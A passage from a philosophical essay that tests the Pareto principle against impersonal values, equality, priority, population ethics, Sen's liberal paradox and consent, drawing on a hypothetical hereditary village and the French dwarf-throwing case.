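Moore's theory of punishment does support an overall verdict of this kind. He thought the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted vice and pain as each bad, but their combination in one life as good as a whole. Suppose a man's vice has a value of −10, his pain has a value of −5, and their combination adds 8. The total is −10 if he does not suffer and −7 if he does, so his suffering makes things better.

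Suppose ten pirates murder everyone aboard a ship and settle on an uninhabited island, where they will never harm anyone again. In one future the island is fertile and they live in comfort. In the other it is barren and they suffer for the rest of their lives. Every pirate prefers the fertile island, which is better for each of them and worse for nobody. If Moore's calculation is right, the barren island is better overall.

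Many people would accept that verdict, including some who have little sympathy for impersonal values. In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) uses a version of the Pareto principle to argue that equality has no value in itself. But he restricts the principle to cases where people deserve the benefits they receive, or at least do not deserve to go without them, because a retributivist might think it bad for wrongdoers to fare well. Adler, by contrast, holds that the moral weight of a gain or loss does not depend on desert, and argues that making it depend on desert leads to inconsistencies. He acknowledges that people who believe in desert will count this against his view.

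Even if desert can outweigh a unanimous preference, it does not make the village morally unacceptable. The villagers inherit their ranks, so a critic can say that the landowners do not deserve their advantages. But the latrine-clearers have done nothing wrong, and desert gives no reason to prefer a state in which they are worse off too.

### Levelling down

Equality seems better suited to the village. Philosophers usually discuss equality of welfare rather than equality of rank, and the standard objection to valuing it concerns levelling down. Suppose a change lowers Ana's welfare from 100 to 55 and Ben's from 60 to 55. Both are worse off, but if inequality is bad in itself, the change has removed something bad. Critics find it perverse to call the change good even in one respect.

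Most egalitarians accept that the change is better in one respect but deny that it is better overall. To see when they can hold both views consistently, suppose a state's score is its total welfare minus *k* times the welfare gap between Ana and Ben, where *k* is the weight given to equality.

| Weight of equality (*k*) | Score of (100, 60) | Score of (55, 55) | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
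| 0.5 | 160 − 20 = 140 | 110 | (100, 60) |
| 1 | 160 − 40 = 120 | 110 | (100, 60) |
| 2 | 160 − 80 = 80 | 110 | (55, 55) |

The score equals (1 + *k*) times the lower welfare level plus (1 − *k*) times the higher one. If *k* is between 0 and 1, making both people worse off always lowers the score. An egalitarian with such a *k* thinks that equality matters even when it benefits nobody, but she never ranks a state above one that is better for everyone. An egalitarian whose *k* is greater than 1 sometimes ranks a state above one that is better for everyone.

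Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not apply to her, because it concerns standards that can distinguish between two states even when each person has the same utility in both. Two such states cannot differ in equality of welfare, but they can differ in equality of rank, since the villagers could have the same welfare levels under the hierarchy as in the open order.

That makes it harder for someone who values equality of rank to say only that the open order is "better in one respect". In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and which affects their overall value. They argue that if one thing is better than another on some dimension, and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. So if equality of rank is a dimension of value, and the villagers' welfare and everything else of value are the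 same in both orders, the open order is better overall. Unless equality of rank merely breaks ties, the open order will still be better when everyone in it is very slightly worse off. A critic who values equality of rank therefore can't easily deny that it sometimes outweighs a small loss to everyone, though she can deny that it ever outweighs a large one.

Temkin and Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who made the levelling-down objection famous, disagree about why levelling down seems pointless. Temkin thinks the objection is plausible only to people who already accept the Slogan, and he thinks the saints and sinners refute the Slogan. According to Huemer, Parfit thinks the objection is more plausible than the person-affecting claim and does not depend on it. Someone could believe that it is bad when sinners prosper, even if this harms no one, and still see nothing bad about an inequality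 that harms no one. Parfit seems right. Equality may not be valuable even if there are impersonal values, so Temkin's case does not vindicate it.

An egalitarian could also avoid the objection by adopting Andrew Mason's proposal, which Huemer mentions, that inequality is bad in itself only when it disadvantages someone. The gap between 100 and 60 would then count against the first state if Ben could have had more, but not if the only alternative were (55, 55). Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes a strict view on which a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to other states. Mason's proposal does not fit this view, because it makes the badness of an inequality depend on how people would have fared otherwise. The proposal also removes the critic's objection to the village if the hierarchy disadvantages nobody.

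### Priority for the worse off

Parfit's alternative to equality is the priority view, on which a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. The gap between people does not matter in itself. We can represent the view by adding up the square roots of people's welfare levels. Hedden and Muñoz use this formula for balance between the different goods in one life, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The state (49, 49) scores 7 + 7 = 14, while (100, 0) scores 10 + 0 = 10, although its total welfare is higher. The priority view therefore favours many of the same transfers as egalitarianism.

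But it never favours levelling down, because lowering anyone's welfare lowers the score. The state (100, 60) scores about 17.7, and (55, 55) about 14.8. (Ingmar Persson argues that the priority view nevertheless commits its supporters to an impersonal value that increases as people become worse off. Adler and Nils Holtug have replied to him.)

Huemer rejects both the priority view and egalitarianism, using three possible worlds.

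| World | First million people | Second million people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 each | Do not exist | 101 million |
| A+ | 102 each | 1 each | 103 million |
| B | 50 each | 50 each | 100 million |

His argument has three steps.

1. A+ is better than A. The first million are better off in it, and the second million have lives that are just worth living, which he thinks is better for them than not existing.
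2. A is better than B. It has a higher total and a higher average, and neither world has any inequality.
3. "Better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, so A+ must also be better than B.

Egalitarians and supporters of the priority view would normally say the opposite about A+ and B, which contain the same people. Moving from A+ to B would raise a million people from 1 to 50 and lower another million from 102 to 50.

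A supporter of the priority view can reject the second step. If each life counts for the square root of its welfare, a life at 101 counts for about 10 and two lives at 50 together count for about 14, so B is better than A. Huemer replies that this begs the question, because it uses the theory under attack to reject a premise that is plausible on other grounds. He reviews eight theories of how to rank populations of different sizes and finds that none favours B over A. He adds that people's intuitions about equality vary with their politics, whereas his premises appeal to people on all sides.

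Huemer shows that one of these claims must be rejected, but not that it should be the priority view. He concludes that a million people should stay at a level where life is barely worth living, because if they were raised to 50, people at 102 would lose slightly more than the million would gain. This is hard to accept, at least as hard as doubting a premise about populations of different sizes. Agreement on that premise may also be shallow, since few people have thought much about such comparisons or have political commitments about them.

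Huemer's Pareto principle would not settle the village's case anyway. Besides the condition about desert, it applies only if the two worlds have no morally relevant differences other than how much welfare people have. Huemer gives virtue, knowledge and freedom as examples of such differences. The hierarchy differs from the open order in freedom because it restricts what people may own, whom they may marry and what work they may do.

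### Who counts as everyone

In the first step of his argument, Huemer treats A+ as better even for people who do not exist in A. Some philosophers object that a person who does not exist has no welfare level, not even zero, and so cannot be worse off. Huemer answers that a life of constant agony seems worse than no life, so by symmetry a good life should be better than none. He adds that a well-informed, self-interested person with a good life would be glad to exist.

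Adler notes that most philosophers who work on populations assume that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. On this assumption, the person-affecting claim faces what Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the villagers must decide whether to conserve their soil or exhaust it. The decision will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the people alive under one policy will be different individuals from those who would have lived under the other.

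| Policy | Present villagers | Future people if they conserve | Future people if they deplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 60 each | 80 each | Do not exist |
| Deplete | 62 each | Do not exist | 20 each |

Suppose that the two future groups are the same size, and that a life at 20 is worth living. Depletion is better for the present villagers and not worse for the future people at 20, who would not otherwise have existed. So conservation is better for no one, and the overall version of the person-affecting claim implies that it cannot be the better policy. The result would be the same if the second group's lives were terrible. Late in his life, Parfit called this version of the claim "deeply mistaken".

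Few people would deny that conservation is much better overall, so the case is more damaging to the person-affecting claim than unseen beauty or levelling down. It also shows how everyone alive can prefer the worse state. But conservation is still better because of how well people's lives go, so the case does not support values like beauty or equality of rank. Parfit distinguished "narrow" principles about what is better or worse for people from "wide" ones about what is good or bad for them. Someone can prefer conservation on a wide principle because it leads to lives that are better for the people who live them.

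The problem also arises for the hierarchy itself, because rank determines whom people may marry. In an open order, some of the latrine-clearers' children would marry the children of tenants or landowners, and before long the village would contain different people. A girl born into the lowest rank two generations from now could not truthfully say that the open order would have been better for her, if never existing would have been neither better nor worse for her.

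A defender of unanimity might respond by counting only the people who exist in both states. Temkin showed in 1987 that this can make the ranking of states circular. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) presents his example with three people, whose welfare levels are as follows.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 2 | 1 | Does not exist |
| *v* | 1 | Does not exist | 2 |
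| *w* | Does not exist | 2 | 1 |

Only Ana exists in both *u* and *v*, and she is better off in *u*, so *u* ranks above *v*. Only Carla exists in both *v* and *w*, and she is better off in *v*, so *v* ranks above *w*. Only Ben exists in both *w* and *u*, and he is better off in *w*, so *w* ranks above *u*. These rankings form a cycle. Yet all three states contain one person at 2 and one at 1, so an impartial judge would call them equally good.

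In each of these comparisons, however, a single person decides the ranking. Sakamoto shows that the circle remains even if a state ranks higher only when all but one of the possible people are better off in it and the remaining person does not favour the other state. His proof covers groups of any size greater than one, and for three people it produces six states.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
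| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Does not exist |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | Does not exist | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Does not exist | 4 | 2 |

For each state from 1 to 5, everyone who exists in both that state and the next is better off in the earlier one. But Ben and Carla are both better off in state 6 than in state 1, and Ana does not exist in state 6, so the comparisons again form a circle.

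Temkin himself accepts that "better than" can be circular. Huemer gives the standard objection that a person with circular preferences would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with what she started with, minus the fees. A less drastic way to avoid the circle is to restrict the Pareto principle to states that contain exactly the same people. The principle then keeps its full force for a fixed population, but it does not apply to the question of the village's soil or of whether the hierarchy should last another century.

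It would not help to say that adding or removing a person is neither good nor bad if nobody else is affected, because Sakamoto shows that this view conflicts with the weak Pareto principle itself. On this view, a state with Ana and Ben at (50, 50) is exactly as good as one in which Ana never exists and Ben is at 50. That state is exactly as good as (51, 50), which adds Ana at a higher level. Repeating the two steps for Ben leads to (51, 51). The view therefore implies that (50, 50) is as good as (51, 51), although both people are better off in the second.

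The remaining option is to compare existence with non-existence. If not existing counts as a welfare level of zero, the three states in Temkin's example become (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Between any two of them, one person gains 2 and the others lose 1 each, so no state is better for everyone and the circle does not arise. Adler takes this approach, giving each person a claim to whichever state is better for her, even if she exists in only one of them. The future people at 80 then have stronger claims to conservation than those at 20 have to depletion. On Adler's theory, the ranking of two states with the same number of people does not depend on who those people are.

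This saves the person-affecting claim from the non-identity problem, but it has drawbacks. Adler accepts that, if welfare is measurable, his theory implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Sakamoto points out that setting the threshold above zero creates a different problem, because a large society of people who are happy but slightly below the threshold would rank below a single person who reaches it.

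The theory also makes unanimity much rarer. If people who would exist only in the open order count, and their lives would be worth living, each of them has a claim to the open order. Even a unanimous preference among the present villagers cannot cancel these claims. The villagers' descendants under the hierarchy also have claims, so which state is better depends on the strength of the claims on each side. The Pareto principle does not apply because the people it would have to cover do not agree.

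### How much welfare can explain

One way defenders of the person-affecting claim can explain the remaining cases is to say that people who judge a state worse are responding to effects on welfare that they have been told to ignore. It is difficult to imagine a heap of filth without imagining its sight and smell. In ordinary life, inequality tends to bring humiliation and domination, and unpunished crime encourages more crime, so people may react badly to both even in examples that exclude these effects.

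This explanation works well for unseen beauty, especially since Moore lost confidence in his own verdict. It is also plausible for levelling down, where many people are not drawn to (55, 55) once they are sure it helps nobody. It is less convincing for the pirates, because someone who fully accepts that the victims are dead and the pirates are no danger to anyone may still think the pirates should not live in comfort. The explanation does not apply to the soil case, where the relevant effects on welfare are obvious.

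They can also say that welfare includes more than pleasure or satisfied preferences. If virtue and achievement are part of a good life, the people in Ross's virtuous world are better off than those in the vicious one, so the virtuous world is better for someone. Adler's theory is compatible with this reply because he takes no position on whether welfare consists in mental states, satisfied preferences or objective goods.

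Desert is harder to treat as a benefit to someone. Ross later described justice as a "situational good", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a good that consists in relations between individuals, not in anyone's activities or enjoyments. A defender of the person-affecting claim could argue that the pirates are better off for suffering as they deserve, as Socrates argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that just punishment benefits the wrongdoer. But if every value must count as a benefit to someone, even to people who seem worse off for it, the claim no longer excludes anything.

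On the broader account of welfare, the village's critic could argue that a latrine-clearer misses out on knowledge, achievement and standing among her neighbours, and that these losses make her life worse even though she prefers it. The open order would then be better for her. The critic would be rejecting preferentism rather than appealing to impersonal value, and would have to explain how a life can be better for a woman who would turn it down even knowing what it offers.

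If the latrine-clearers are better off under the hierarchy even on this broader account, the critic can appeal only to equality of rank. She may believe that equal rank outweighs a trivial loss to everyone. But to condemn a hierarchy that makes every villager's life much better, she would have to give equal rank far more weight than most egalitarians give equal welfare, since they think (55, 55) is worse overall than (100, 60).

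## Rights, consent and the limits of agreement

A critic of the village can object, without valuing equal rank, that the hierarchy takes decisions away from the people who ought to make them. A latrine-clearer's daughter is not allowed to choose her trade, buy a field or marry a tenant's son, and many people think these choices should be hers whatever her neighbours prefer. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that guaranteeing people even a very small set of such choices can conflict with the weak Pareto principle.

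### One book and two readers

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but the thought of Prude having to read it would please him even more.

| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
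|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Suppose that each man has a say over his own reading, so that when two states differ only in whether he reads the book, the state he prefers is better for society.

1. "No one reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. He prefers not to read, so "no one reads" is better.
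2. "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Lewd does. He prefers to read, so "Lewd reads" is better.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the weak Pareto principle "Prude reads" is better.

"Prude reads" is therefore better than "Lewd reads", which is better than "no one reads", which is better than "Prude reads". Whichever state society picks, another is better.

Sen's theorem generalises the example. No rule for ranking states can avoid circles for every possible set of preferences, obey the weak Pareto principle, and also give at least two people a say over at least one pair of states each. In the example, the two pairs share a state, "no one reads". If they share none, different preferences cause the trouble. Let Ana have the say over *p* and *q*, and Ben over *r* and *s*. Ana's ranking, from best to worst, is *s*, *p*, *q*, *r*, and Ben's is *q*, *r*, *s*,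 *p*. Ana's say makes *p* better than *q*. Both prefer *q* to *r*. Ben's say makes *r* better than *s*. Both prefer *s* to *p*, which closes the circle. (If Ana and Ben had a say over the same pair, the rule would contradict itself as soon as they disagreed.)

Other ideas of freedom run into the same difficulty. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. A critic of the village might prefer this account, since the council has a great deal of power over the lowest rank. But *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List 2004) shows that republican freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition and also conflicts with the weak Pareto principle. List adds that republicans cannot easily avoid the conflict by limiting the preferences that the rule has to handle.

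### Why Sen blames the Pareto principle

The proof does not show which condition to drop. Sen's case against the Pareto principle rests on what the two men's shared preference is about. Left to themselves, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not. Both prefer that Prude read it instead, because Prude wants to keep it from Lewd and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. Each is willing to give up what he would choose for himself to control what the other does. The Pareto principle gives this agreement the same weight as a shared preference for tea over coffee, and so ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, even though Lewd wants to read it and Prude hates it.

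Sen did not conclude that unanimity counts for nothing. Chang quotes him conceding that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. His complaint is that the principle takes no account of people's reasons. (A gentler remedy would be to remove meddlesome preferences first and then apply the principle to the rest.)

Sen's condition gives the critic of the village only limited support. It defines a right by what a person prefers, so her right is violated only when her preference is overridden. Suppose a latrine-clearer wants the ranks to stay but would like to own a field. The hierarchy then overrides her preference about her own life, which violates the condition. If she does not want a field, the condition is not violated, even though the council would have stopped her from buying one.

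### Letting people trade their rights

The two men could make a deal. If Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, both get a state they prefer to "Lewd reads", and it seems odd for liberals to protect people from a bargain they would both welcome.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard turned this thought into a rule in 1974. Under it, a person loses his say over two states if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something he likes no better than what he was trying to avoid. Prude would use his say to move from "Prude reads" to "no one reads". Lewd would then use his own to move to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes less than "Prude reads", so Prude loses his say. Lewd keeps his, because using it leads from "no one reads" to "Lewd reads" and then, by unanimous preference, to "Prude reads", which is Lewd's favourite. The remaining comparisons rank "Prude reads"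 first, "Lewd reads" second and "no one reads" last, without a circle.

Chang also favours alienable rights, which their holders can give up, and argues that they follow naturally from familiar liberal principles. Here he applies his general rule that the Pareto principle takes priority over fairness.

The drawback of Gibbard's rule is that rights are no longer guarantees, since whether Prude still has a say over his own reading depends on what Lewd would do next. Under the rule, Prude also counts as having waived his right because of what he prefers, although he has not offered Lewd anything or agreed to anything. Preference is easily mistaken for agreement. The blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a retelling by the philosopher G. A. Cohen in which the two men "agree" that Prude alone will read the book, and this is their joint first preference. In Sen's version they have not spoken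 to each other, and Prude's first preference is that nobody reads it.

An actual agreement would also be hard to keep. The post suggests that the story makes more sense if Prude will read the book only if Lewd does not. Suppose each man has a copy and the two make that bargain. The table gives a possible ranking of the four results, with 4 as the best and Prude's rank listed first.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
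|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Prude does not read | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Prude does better by not reading and Lewd does better by reading, whatever the other does. If each follows his own interest, they end up at (2, 2), although both prefer (3, 3). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to an outcome both like less than the one they would reach by cooperating. To enforce the bargain, someone would have to check that Prude was actually reading the book and that Lewd had no hidden copy. Sen later objected that such enforcement would itself seriously intrude on liberty. He also pointed out that people who care about running their own lives might decline to bargain at all.

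### Limits on the options

Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen was wrong to use rights to rank outcomes for society, because rights instead limit which outcomes are available. A man's right to live in either Massachusetts or New York lets him choose between them, but it does not make society better if he gets his wish. Once he chooses Massachusetts, outcomes in which he lives in New York are no longer available, and society can decide among the outcomes that people's choices have left open.

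In Sen's example, Prude declines the book, which rules out "Prude reads", and Lewd picks it up, which rules out "no one reads", so only "Lewd reads" remains. The ranking of states contains no cycle because neither man's right affects it. One can keep the weak Pareto principle and say that "Prude reads" would have been better, as long as one adds that nobody was entitled to bring it about against the men's own choices. If the men had actually made a deal, they would have chosen differently, and the result would have been different.

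This reply gives up the assumption that society should bring about the best state it can. It may also be wrong to exclude rights violations from the ranking of states. Sen objected that a violation of someone's rights can itself make a state worse and give bystanders a reason to prevent it. If rights only limit what each agent may do, the victim's rights give a passer-by who could stop a robbery no reason to do so, unless he also has a duty to protect those rights.

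Still, Nozick's account of rights suits the critic of the village better than Sen's. A latrine-clearer lacks the option of buying a field even if she has never wanted one. The critic could even grant that the hierarchy is the better state and still argue that the council had no right to close that option. Nozick was no egalitarian, and he might not have objected to a village where the same families owned all the land through honest purchase. But his account gives the critic grounds to object to a rule that bars people from buying land because of their parents' rank.

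### Preferences about codes of rules

Jonathan Riley, a political theorist, draws a third reply from John Stuart Mill, the Victorian utilitarian who wrote *On Liberty* (1859). On Riley's reading, the Pareto principle applies only to a society's choice of the best code of justice and rights, and to what individuals then choose to do within that code. Nobody should use it to overrule an outcome that people reached by exercising their rights. Riley also distinguishes having a right from how someone exercises it. The code gives Lewd the right to read or not to read, but it doesn't specify which he should do.

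The two men might both accept a code under which adults choose their own books, because each cares about more than one book and would hate to have the other supervise the rest. The code then permits "Lewd reads", and their shared preference for "Prude reads" on this occasion gives no ground for interfering. Similarly, drivers can all favour traffic lights while knowing that the lights will sometimes make them wait on an empty road for no benefit.

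Riley gives up the Pareto principle for single outcomes, the form most economists use. He also has to explain why meddlesome preferences would not return when people choose codes, since people can want to run each other's lives by statute as well as case by case. The village's hierarchy is itself a code, so if unanimous preference selects the code, the village gets fixed ranks. To avoid this, Riley's Mill would have to say that only some preferences about codes count, or that a code must protect certain interests whether or not people value them. Either answer would need a basis other than the Pareto principle.

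### Preferring a state and consenting to it

All three replies treat a deal between the two men as more than matching preferences, because a deal involves consent. Consent, unlike preference, is an act by which a person permits others to do what would otherwise wrong her.

A person can prefer something without consenting to it, or consent to it without preferring it. Ana might be delighted for Ben to borrow her bicycle for the weekend, but if he takes it without asking, he doesn't have her permission. Or she might prefer to keep it at home but lend it anyway because he asked nicely. A patient might prefer having an operation to going without and still refuse it because she wants another week to think, in which case her preference doesn't permit the surgeon to operate.

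Consent is also narrower in scope than preference, because a person can have preferences about anything, including how strangers live, but can consent only on her own behalf. When all the villagers prefer the hierarchy, each of them prefers a state in which certain other people may not own land. If they all consented to it, each would be waiving only her own claim. The landowner's support would add nothing to the latrine-clearer's waiver, and only the people whom the rules restrict could authorize the restrictions.

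Adults who consent to a hereditary rank cannot consent on behalf of their children. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, argued that since a man may sell himself into slavery, a whole people may hand itself over to a ruler. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, whose freedom belongs to them. By the same reasoning, the adults' consent to a hereditary rank would expire within a generation, and their children would have to be asked.

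The adults have probably not consented. Nobody has asked a latrine-clearer whether she accepts her rank, and she has no way to decline it. David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about political consent suggests that she does not consent by staying, either. He compared a poor peasant, who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wage, to a man whom sailors carried on board while he slept. The man does not accept the captain's authority by staying on the ship when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

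Suppose the council did ask. It would first have to give each latrine-clearer the right to buy land, change trades and marry whom she liked, since she cannot waive rights she does not have. She could then decline to use them. If everyone was as content as the example assumes, the village would look much the same, with the same people clearing latrines. But it would now be an open order, whose members keep the old customs by choice and can abandon them without the council's permission. The villagers might object that they value ranks precisely because nobody can leave them, as some couples value a marriage that neither can easily end. In that case they would have to waive the rights permanently, which raises the question of whether they can.

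### What nobody can sign away

Block's *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who defines a right as inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to extinguish it or transfer it to someone else. On this definition, an owner may keep an inalienable right even if he sincerely tries to give it up.

In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. Mill's usual reason for not interfering with a person's voluntary choices is respect for his liberty. Such a choice is also evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. But a person who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide what to do with himself. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone should be "free not to be free".

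The part of this argument about evidence is strong. The man's signature is evidence of what he wanted on the day he signed, but much weaker evidence of what he will find bearable in twenty years, when he will know far more about his master and nobody will be consulting him. The other part is weaker, because Mill would allow plenty of choices that put all of a person's later freedom at risk, such as joining an expedition from which few people return. Libertarian defenders of slavery contracts use the case of a father who can pay for the treatment that will save his child only by selling himself to a rich man. He is not foolish or confused, and it would be little comfort to him to hear that the law protects his freedom. Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

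Mill wanted courts to refuse to enforce such a slavery contract, and observed that it was already void in England and most other countries he thought civilised. The father could still work for the rich man without pay for as long as he liked. The courts would only refuse to bring him back if he left. So the state can refuse to enforce his past choice without overriding his present one. His complaint is still genuine, because the rich man will not pay for a promise that nobody will enforce. But he is asking other people to help keep him there later against his will, and they may have their own reasons to refuse.

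The same reasoning applies to a permanent waiver in the village. If a latrine-clearer promised never to own land, and at forty decided to buy a field, the council would have to use force to hold her to her earlier promise. Her past agreement would be some defence of the council, but a much weaker one than her present agreement would be.

### Gladiators who volunteer

Slavery contracts bind people in the future, but some agreements are troubling even if nobody ever regrets them. In *Slaves, Gladiators, and Death*, Ramsay (2017) reports that the conservative writer Irving Kristol used the example of voluntary gladiator fights to argue against liberals who let consent settle what the law may forbid. In the example, two adults agree to fight to the death before an audience that wants to watch. Kristol thought that liberals know the state should ban such a contest but cannot explain why, and must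 therefore admit that the moral standards of the majority can override consent.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took up the gladiator example in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of his work on the limits of the criminal law. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg denied that preventing someone from harming himself is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He also accepted the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, that a person who consents suffers no wrong. On this view, a gladiator who consented to the fight and died has lost his life but has no grievance against the man who killed him. That leaves the crowd's enjoyment of the killing to object to. Feinberg called an evil "free-floating" if it gives nobody a grievance and does not consist in damage to anyone's interests. Believing in such evils means believing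 in impersonal value.

Feinberg granted that such evils exist, and that a stadium cheering at a killing would be one of the worst, but he thought they do not normally justify punishing people. He had two other grounds for stopping the fights. It is hard to be sure that a man who risks death for money has chosen freely, and crowds that learn to enjoy bloodshed may become dangerous to people who never agreed to anything. Both worries are reasonable, but few people who want a ban would drop it on learning that the fighters had passed every test of competence and that watching had not made the spectators dangerous. Those people think either that some free-floating evils are bad enough to forbid, or that the fighters' consent fails for a reason other than ignorance or pressure.

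### Manuel Wackenheim's objection

French courts decided a milder case of this sort, in which the man a ban was meant to protect opposed it. In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began letting discotheque customers throw him onto an air bed. He wore protective gear, and the company that staged the shows paid him. In October of that year the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show, and Wackenheim and the company challenged the ban in court. They won in the lower court, but in October 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the decision.

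In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the Conseil d'État held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. The judges reasoned that a dwarf-throwing show undermined human dignity by its very object, because it used a disabled person as a missile and presented him to the public as disabled. A mayor could therefore ban the show without any special local reason, even if the organisers had made it safe and the performer took part willingly and for pay.

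Wackenheim had a good objection to the bans. According to Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, Wackenheim had been lonely and unemployed before the company hired him. The job gave him a place in a troupe, 20,000 francs a month and, for the first time, ambitions of his own. The bans, which the Interior Ministry had recommended, took these away in the name of his dignity. Frydman, the commissioner responsible for giving the court an independent opinion, found the objection morally embarrassing but advised the judges to reject it.

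He argued that dignity is an absolute concept that cannot depend on each person's view of it, just as a victim's willingness does not excuse an assault under French criminal law. He added that the state may protect people from themselves, as it does when it makes motorcyclists wear helmets. He thought payment made matters worse, because dignity should not be for sale. He also argued that letting Wackenheim continue would put one man's advantage above the humiliation of a whole community.

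The comparison with helmets is weak. A helmet prevents an injury that the rider also wants to avoid. Wackenheim already wore padding, and the press put the French record throw at 3.30 metres. The remaining injury was to his dignity, and he denied suffering it. Treating dignity as absolute does not help much, because somebody still has to say what it requires. Frydman himself pointed out that views on what it requires shift over time. He thought that people a century before the case minded erotic shows more than the display of human "curiosities" at fairs, and that the reverse had probably become true since. In 1924 the same court let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and sometimes savage.

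His point about the community is much better. He argued that the shows were popular because they fed the idea that some people's bodies make them second-rate human beings. A French association of people of short stature protested publicly, and so did Mimie Mathy, a well-known actress with dwarfism. They had not consented to the shows, and they had to live among the customers. But if the ban protects them, the case shows only that Wackenheim could not consent for anyone else, not that consent is powerless. To test Frydman's stronger claim, one would have to suppose that everybody with dwarfism approved of the shows. Frydman would still have called them an affront to dignity, but it would be much harder to say whose dignity they offended.

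Wackenheim took his complaint to the United Nations, where he argued that there was no work for people like him in France and that dignity consists in having a job. His lawyer asked whether mayors should now censor morality and whether courts should rule on citizens' happiness. By the time the UN Human Rights Committee decided *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the company had stopped the shows and he was out of work. The Committee had declared his other claims inadmissible, so it considered only whether the ban discriminated against him, and it found no violation. It reasoned that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary to protect public order, which involves human dignity. The Committee did not explain why his consent made no difference.

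The lawyer's fear about censorship has proved partly right. In *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), the Conseil d'État held that a town could not ban all advertising for certain messaging services merely because the services were immoral, and that the town had produced nothing to support its claim about dignity. In 2014, however, the same court relied partly on dignity to stop a show by the comedian Dieudonné. The French textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls that order controversial. In 2025, Morsang-sur-Orge marked the thirtieth anniversary of its own case with a week of talks on human dignity.

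*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency. A critic of the village can object on grounds of agency. Wackenheim applied for his work, bargained over it and could leave it, whereas the latrine-clearers inherited theirs and the council bars them from any other. Anyone who thinks the French judges wronged Wackenheim by taking away an occupation he had chosen has even more reason to object to a council that never lets people choose one.

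### Worse, but not ours to prevent

Even if the hierarchy violates rights, that does not settle who may intervene. Mill faced a similar question over the Mormons in Utah, who then practised polygamy. He detested the institution, which he thought chained half the community for the benefit of the other half. But the women entered it voluntarily, as far as outsiders could tell, and he opposed contemporaries who wanted to suppress it by force. He thought distant strangers could send missionaries, but had no right to abolish an arrangement that seemed to satisfy everyone directly concerned, so long as those who suffered under the bad law did not ask for help.

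Mill opposed intervention on the condition that the community left its neighbours alone and gave anyone who was dissatisfied complete freedom to leave. His position is consistent because the reasons that make a state of affairs worse are different from the reasons that entitle someone to use force. Anyone who wants to intervene has to consider what force would do, whether milder means would work, and what would happen to the people they mean to help. The French ministry's circular shows the danger of neglecting the last point, since it made no provision for the man who lost his living.

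It also matters who is acting. Before any outsider interferes, the village council is already using force, or is ready to, whenever a latrine-clearer tries to buy a field. The council needs to justify that force, and the fact that the people it restrains prefer the hierarchy is a poor substitute for their consent. If a latrine-clearer leaves and the council asks for her back, a neighbouring town can refuse to return her without overruling anything she has agreed to, even if it has no right to send in its constables.

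## Agreement that rests on malice, sacrifice or conflicting beliefs

Sen objected that the Pareto principle takes no account of people's reasons for their preferences. The two readers in his example wanted to control each other's lives, but an agreement can also be suspect when nobody is meddling. People may be sacrificing themselves or wishing each other harm, or they may agree only because they expect different outcomes.

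### Choosing to live worse

Suppose a storm drowns forty people from a fishing town, and all the survivors want to build a stone monument to them. It will cost each of them a fifth of their income for ten years, so they will eat less and work longer. They know this, and none of them expects any pleasure from the monument. They think they owe it to the dead.

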